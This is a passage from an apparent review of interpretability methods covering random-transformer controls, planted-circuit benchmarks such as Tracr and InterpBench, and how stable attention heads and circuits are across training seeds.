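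Checking whether features recur can add information to the scores. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high automated scores for a random GPT-2, but the model's features did not recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder with other seeds. Recurrence is a demanding standard, though, because often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features stay the same across seeds, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

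Méloux and colleagues argue that many better methods, such as probes with limited capacity, are themselves statistical remedies. This is their answer to researchers who would respond to bad results with better methods instead of more statistics. They agree that exploratory work shouldn't have to meet these standards, because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. Pollak's log is work of this kind. Méloux and colleagues also call the comparison with random networks a low bar. It can remove false discoveries, but several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well, as they did in the XOR network.

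### Random transformers with trained embeddings

The untrained control is harder to interpret if some of its parts are trained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the attention and MLP weights of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the token embeddings, positional embeddings and unembedding.

| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
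|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding a value by its marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The second task is the most relevant to attention patterns. The model reads a sequence such as "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b" and must answer 2. In a random transformer with trained embeddings, a head in the first layer made each value attend to the marker just before it, and a head in the second layer made the final b attend to the 2. The first pattern is previous-token attention, and it came from query and key matrices that training never changed. When Zhong and Andreas froze the positional embeddings as well, accuracy on this task was still 98.5%.

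This is possible because attention scores depend on the product of the matrices and the embeddings. Training can leave a random matrix unchanged and adjust the embeddings until the product is useful. The four score tables described earlier include the embeddings, so they would still show what such a model had learned, even though the query and key matrices alone would look random.

Zhong and Andreas also tested memorisation, which is closer to Pollak's task. Their models had to learn a random table of 262,144 entries, which assigns one of 512 values to each pair of 512 possible integers. A fully trained transformer of width 128 memorised 80.5% of the table, and a random one with trained embeddings memorised 4.5%. That 4.5% is still about 11,900 pairs, far more than the 277 trigrams implied by Pollak's figures, so training the embeddings alone might be enough for a list of that length. However,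 Pollak's model is a quarter as wide, and the random transformers got much worse as they became narrower.

*Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) gives these results a theoretical basis. It shows that, given suitable embeddings, a randomly initialised transformer can almost surely simulate any target transformer within size limits.

An experimenter should say which parts of an "untrained" control are random. If the embeddings come from the trained model, the control may contain some of what that model learned, so finding the pattern there wouldn't show that the architecture produced it. Training only the embeddings is still useful as a separate experiment. If it reproduces previous-token attention after prefix pairs, the model can learn the trigrams without adjusting its query and key matrices.

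### Testing the method on planted circuits

Researchers can use control models to check whether a method finds circuits where none exist, but to check whether it finds real ones, they need models whose circuits they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the program is the correct explanation of the model. According to the paper, compiled models are limited in what they can express and in how efficient and realistic they are.

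Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of the weights and activations in a compiled model are zero. A method could do well on such a model just by looking for nonzero values. They therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to follow known circuits. Their collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for picking out the name that is not repeated.

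The training method swaps activity between inputs. Suppose that, in the planted circuit, one head's output should indicate whether X came before Y. The researchers would run the model on a sequence that contains the pair, but replace that head's output with its output from a sequence without the pair. Training then penalises the model if its answer differs from what the known program predicts after the swap.

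This alone doesn't stop other parts of the model from helping with the task, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activity of components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the answer. Components outside the intended circuit often affected the output without this step, but had little effect in the same kind of test when it was included.

On the benchmark, ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, did better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier work had found the two methods hard to tell apart. The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the models. They found very small gradients in them, which could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. They call the benchmark a worst case, arguing that a method that fails on such small models will also fail on large ones. The small gradients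 weaken that argument, because a method could fail here for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinarily trained models.

The planted circuits may not be completely accurate either. Some components outside the circuit affected the output when Gupta and colleagues set them to zero instead of swapping in activity from other inputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but note that researchers widely consider setting activity to zero unreliable. Their models' weights were distributed much more like those of ordinary models than compiled weights were, but similar distributions don't guarantee similar mechanisms.

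An experimenter could check the tests for prefix pairs and positions on 20 small models built by hand. In ten, the last position would attend to its neighbour only after a listed pair. In the other ten, a random vector in slot 50 would cause the attention. A colleague who didn't know which were which could then apply the tests. If the tests can't tell the two groups apart, they are unlikely to settle the question for a trained model.

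### How far circuits recur across seeds

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained language models in 26 configurations, using 50 seeds for most of them and five for the largest, a 12-layer GPT-2. To compare two heads, they took the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no overlap, and averaged it over a set of prompts. They then matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs.

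In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and deeper models were less stable than shallow ones. Training with AdamW, which includes weight decay, made heads more similar across seeds in the deeper models and in all the attention-only ones, and it hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

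Heads were also less stable on longer prompts. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but the measure itself probably contributes. Compare a head that spreads its attention evenly with one that attends only to its own token. The cosine similarity of their patterns over $n$ tokens is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n\right)},$$

which is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. The two heads behave in the same way on both prompts, but they look much more alike on the short one.

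High similarity across seeds isn't evidence of learning either, because heads in untrained models spread their attention almost evenly and would therefore match one another nearly perfectly. A stability score needs an untrained baseline, like any other measure.

Comparing weights directly would have the opposite problem. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers on the same four-state Markov chain. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, but their weights had almost no similarity. In each model he found a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional hidden state that was enough for the task, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. These subspaces were nearly perpendicular across models but carried almost the same information, with correlations of about 0.99.

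The agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because the chain has only four different sets of next-token probabilities, and four points span at most three dimensions. It still shows that a model's internal directions can be arbitrary. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly proposes that models with different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation. Attention patterns and token tables don't have this problem, because every run of a trigram model uses the same tokens and positions.

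Different seeds can also produce different circuits. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer model that can solve an in-context task with any of three circuits. The researchers trained it with several thousand seeds and found that the starting weights influenced which circuit the model learned. They restricted training to seven directions in weight space, so ordinary training might produce a different mix. Still, someone who analysed only one run could easily mistake its circuit for the only solution.

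Reports of stability across seeds don't always involve retraining the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reran its analysis with 40 seeds and found nearly the same circuits each time, which shows that the method is consistent but doesn't test how training varies. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses seeds to choose random attention heads for comparison. It recommends at least five seeds when removing those heads has a large or unexpected effect, and describes one as adequate when the effect is small and in the expected direction.

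Even retraining can be misleading for Pollak's last position. If slot 50 had no target and the optimiser used strong weight decay, the slot's positional vector would shrink almost to zero in every run. The last position might then attend to its neighbour every time, even though this pattern was not part of the trigram circuit.
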